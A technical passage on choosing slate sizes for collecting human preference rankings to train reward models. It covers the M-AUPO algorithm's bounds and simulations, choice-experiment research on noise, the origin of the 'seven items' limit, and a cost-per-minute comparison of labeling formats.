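After T rounds, M-AUPO's final policy gives the response with the highest fitted reward. Lee and colleagues prove that, with high probability, its expected loss of reward on a random prompt is at most on the order of

$$\frac dT\sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{1}{|S_t|}}$$

where d is the number of features and S_t is the slate in round t. This leaves out logarithms and a term that matters less as T grows. If every slate has K responses, the bound is d/√(KT), so slates of eight need a quarter as many rounds as pairs for the same guarantee.

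The proof compares the policy's response with the best one. The loss from picking the wrong one is at most the uncertainty about their reward gap, times a factor that grows with √d. M-AUPO starts from the highest-scoring pair and never lets the score fall, so the slate it shows scores at least as high as the pair in the proof. The score is an average per response, so ranking the slate yields about |S_t| times the score in new information. The total over all rounds can't exceed roughly d log T. Longer slates reach this limit sooner, so the scores have to fall sooner, and the bound on the loss falls with them.

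Lee and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee a loss below the order of d/(K√T), which is smaller than the upper bound by a factor of √K. If some method achieved this lower bound, it would need only a sixteenth as many rounds with slates of eight as with pairs. The upper bound probably has the right rate, because a ranking can't contain more information than the K noisy impressions behind it.

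Earlier bounds for ranking feedback grew with K instead. The table shows how each bound changes when slates of seven responses replace pairs and everything else stays the same.

| Work | What the learner selects | Dependence on K | Change from K = 2 to K = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Nothing, since the data already exist | K² | 12 times as large |
| *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* | Which lists people rank | K³ | 43 times as large |
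| Thekumparampil and colleagues | K items from one list | K³ | 43 times as large |
| Lee and colleagues | Up to K responses to a random prompt | 1/√K | About half as large |

Zhu and colleagues' bound grows with the slate size K because its proof relies on worst-case values for the noise and the curvature, which become more extreme as the slate grows. This growth doesn't mean that longer rankings are worse. Lee and colleagues instead track the curvature of each choice as it arrives, and need the worst case only for a limited number of warm-up rounds, when uncertainty is still large.

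The term left out above comes from those warm-up rounds. In the pair-splitting version it is d²e^(6B)/T, where B ≥ 1 is the largest allowed length of the weight vector. With five features, slates of five and B = 1, this term is larger than the main one for roughly the first 20 million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms. In the full-likelihood version it is K⁴ times larger. The theorem therefore describes the rate only after many rounds, and the evidence that longer slates help within a realistic number of rounds comes from simulations.

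### Tests with simulated rankings

Lee and colleagues first tested M-AUPO on artificial data with five features, 100 prompts and 100 candidate responses per prompt. Over 200 rounds, its loss fell as they raised the maximum slate size from 2 to 3, 5, 7 and 10. They then used 5,000 prompts from TREC-DL, which has 100 candidate answers per question, and 5,000 from Nectar, which has seven. They used the language model Gemma-2B to turn each prompt and answer into 2,048 features. Over 20,000 rounds, the loss again fell as they raised the maximum slate size from 2 to 7.

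The next table gives the loss in the last round for M-AUPO and three alternatives. One shows random slates. Another, Best&Ref, always shows two responses, the one with the highest fitted reward and a random one. Slates were limited to five responses on the artificial data and three on TREC-DL and Nectar. Lee and colleagues rescaled the scores for TREC-DL and Nectar, so only scores in the same column are comparable.

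| Method | Artificial, full likelihood | Artificial, pair splitting | TREC-DL | Nectar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DopeWolfe | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.58 | 0.23 |
| Best&Ref | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Random slates | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| M-AUPO | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

On the artificial data, random slates of five had slightly more than half the loss of Best&Ref's pairs, and choosing the responses carefully at least halved that loss. On Nectar, random slates of three did no better than the pairs, so the improvement there depended on choosing the responses well. M-AUPO often showed fewer responses than the limit allowed on Nectar, with an average of 4.8 when the limit was seven and 4.5 when it was five.

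DopeWolfe's scores are weak evidence about optimal design in general, because it was designed for a single list and here had to treat every prompt separately. In a test with only one prompt, it did slightly better than M-AUPO. Its loss also fell as slates grew, even though its theoretical bound rises, which is further evidence that the older bounds are loose. However, it is slow, taking 331 seconds for 200 rounds with slates of ten, compared with 1.3 seconds for M-AUPO with pair splitting.

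No person ranked responses in these tests. For TREC-DL and Nectar, a reward model based on Mistral-7B provided both the rankings and the standard for measuring the loss. Fatigue and skimming, which could make a person rank seven answers less carefully than two, don't affect a reward model. The prompts were also less varied than their number suggests. Lee and colleagues sampled them from an exponential distribution with a rate of 0.1, which favours those early in the list. If that rate applies per prompt, about 99% of the rounds used the first 46 prompts.

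The results also apply only to rankings. M-AUPO's advantage on long slates comes from the successive choices within each ranking, and a person who names only the best response makes only one choice. For single choices, Saha and Gopalan proved that longer slates don't improve the worst-case rate.

Pair splitting beat the full likelihood on the artificial data, with a loss of 0.02 instead of 0.04, even though the full likelihood is more precise when people rank whole slates. Lee and colleagues attribute the difference to approximation error. M-AUPO has to score slates before anyone ranks them, and under the full likelihood the score is an average over all the rankings a person might give. They approximated this average with five random rankings, whereas the pair-splitting score is exact. The result is therefore a reason to use pair splitting for selecting slates, but not necessarily for fitting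 the final reward model.

### How people cope with more options

Economists have used choice experiments to study how slate size affects people. These surveys ask respondents to choose among hypothetical options, such as three train journeys, each described by its price, duration and reliability. Researchers fit a logit model and check whether the noise, which corresponds to the temperature, changes with the number of options.

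The number of options usually affects how noisy the choices are, but not always in the same direction. Caussade, Ortúzar and colleagues (2005), in *Assessing the influence of design dimensions on stated choice experiment estimates*, found that the number of options affected the noise, as did the four other survey features they varied. Chung, Boyer and Han (2011), in *How many choice sets and alternatives are optimal?*, let the noise in their model depend on the number of options and the number of questions, and concluded that five options and six questions were best. DeShazo and Fermo had earlier found that noise first fell and then rose as they added options. A few more options may make it easier to find one that suits, until comparing them all becomes too much work.

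Asking more questions seems to do less harm than adding options. *The Dimensionality of a Choice Experiment* cites a study in which people answered 26 questions without clear signs of fatigue, and it treats the number of options as the more critical limit. It also describes an experiment by Meyerhoff and colleagues in which people who saw four or five options besides the status quo seemed more likely to treat price as a sign of quality. Labelers don't see prices, but on a long slate they might treat a response's length or formatting as a sign of quality.

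More noise needn't change what people appear to want. Weng, Morrison and colleagues (2017), in *The Effects of the Number of Alternatives in Choice Experiment Questions*, asked residents of New South Wales about restoring a wetland. Each person saw one, two or three restoration plans alongside the current situation. The fitted weights differed significantly between all three formats, but the amount that people would pay for restoration did not. That amount is a ratio of two weights, so a change in noise that shrinks every weight equally cancels out. (Some of the differences may come from strategy instead, since people may avoid voting for a public project that they expect to lose. Paid labelers have no such reason to misreport.)

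These surveys used short tables of attributes. Four essays are much harder to keep in mind than four train journeys summarized in a table, so noise probably starts to rise at a smaller slate size for long texts than in these surveys, and at a larger one for images that people can take in at a glance.

### Whether people rank the bottom of a slate carelessly

Economists have found since the 1980s that the weights they fit to rankings often shrink as they include lower places, and most have concluded that people rank their less preferred options carelessly. *The seeming unreliability of rank-ordered data as a consequence of model misspecification* (Yan and Yoo, 2014) shows that coherent people can produce the same pattern if their noise isn't Gumbel.

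In one of their examples, three options have true rewards of 2.22, 1.11 and 0, and the noise is normal with the same variance as Gumbel noise. With unlimited data, the logit model gives these estimates:

| Data | Best option | Middle option | Worst option |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choices only | 2.33 | 1.30 | 0 |
| Full rankings | 1.97 | 0.95 | 0 |

The estimates shrink by 15% and 27%, even though everyone ranks all three options using the same three impressions. So shrinking weights alone don't show that labelers are guessing. Repeating the question would help, as with uneven picks from a pair, because people who guess at the lower places will often reorder them the second time.

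### Where the limit of seven comes from

Zhu and colleagues and Shah and colleagues both cite a recommendation to compare no more than seven items. It comes from Saaty and Ozdemir's *Why the magic number seven plus or minus two* (2003), which builds on the psychologist George Miller's 1956 conjecture about the limits of human information processing. But Saaty and Ozdemir's argument concerns a different task, in which a person judges, for every pair in a group, how many times better one item is than the other.

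Such judgements can contradict one another. If A is twice as good as B and B is three times as good as C, then A should be six times as good as C, but the person may say four. For each group size, Saaty and Ozdemir use an index of how inconsistent random judgements would be.

| Items in the group | Random inconsistency | Increase from one item fewer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.37 |
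| 5 | 1.11 | 0.22 |
| 6 | 1.25 | 0.14 |
| 7 | 1.35 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 1.40 | 0.05 |
| 9 | 1.45 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 1.49 | 0.04 |

Özdemir (2017) explains in *Seven* that the increase drops below 0.10 after seven items, and the two researchers consider smaller increases too slight for a person to notice and correct. The limit therefore depends on the chosen threshold, and a threshold of 0.05 would have put it at nine. The calculation uses no data on people picking or ranking responses, so it only weakly supports limiting preference slates to seven. OpenAI's InstructGPT labelers ranked up to nine responses.

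### Information per minute

A developer who pays labelers by the hour should compare formats by information per minute. Suppose that people read 250 words a minute. They need 0.2 minutes to decide between two responses they have read, 0.4 minutes to pick the best of four, and a full minute to rank four. These times are assumptions, as are the word counts in two invented tasks:

- In the essay task, the prompt has 25 words and each response has 250.
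- In the summary task, the prompt is an article of 1,000 words and each response has 100.

If the responses are equally good and the noise is the same in every format, choosing one response from four gives 1.5 times as much information as choosing one from a pair, and ranking all four gives 3.8 times as much. Raising the temperature by 30% divides the information by 1.3², or 1.69. The last three columns of the table compare each format with pairs in the same task.

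| Task and feedback | Minutes per slate | Information per minute, same noise | Information per minute, 30% more noise on slates of four | Extra noise that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays, pair | 2.3 | 1 | 1 | – |
| Essays, single choice from four | 4.5 | 0.77 | 0.45 | No gain to cancel |
| Essays, ranking of four | 5.1 | 1.73 | 1.02 | 31% |
| Summaries, pair | 5.0 | 1 | 1 | – |
| Summaries, single choice from four | 6.0 | 1.25 | 0.74 | 12% |
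| Summaries, ranking of four | 6.6 | 2.90 | 1.72 | 70% |

For single choices, four responses can be worth showing only if the slate takes less than 1.5 times as long as a pair. Ignoring decision time, this requires a prompt that takes longer to read than two of the responses. Even for the summaries, where the prompt is ten times as long as a response, 12% more noise removes the advantage of showing four.

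Whether labelers should rank four essays or compare pairs depends much more on the noise than on the assumed minute for putting the essays in order. Pairs become the better use of labelers' time if the noise rises by 31%, but the ordering time would have to rise from one minute to 4.7.

Noise does less harm when it affects only the lower places in a ranking. If labelers choose their top two essays carefully but guess the order of the other two, a developer can discard that order. The top two places still give 28% more information per minute than pairs, even though the labelers spent the full minute on the ranking.

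The developer can measure the noise instead of assuming it. *The Dimensionality of a Choice Experiment* recommends giving part of the sample only two options, as a baseline for larger sets. Suppose the chilli beats the soup with odds of 1.65 to 1 in pairs, but only 1.45 to 1 among first choices from slates of four. Near-copies in the slates could also change the odds, but if there are none, the temperature is about 35% higher on the slates of four. At that temperature, if the whole ranking is as noisy as the first choices, pairs would be slightly better for the essays, and rankings of four would remain much better for the summaries.

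Detecting such a difference from the chilli and the soup alone would take about 2,400 choices in each format. Pairs of responses with wider reward gaps would require fewer choices. A developer can also pool choices from many different slates by fitting one reward model with a separate temperature for each slate size, much as Chung and colleagues did with their surveys.
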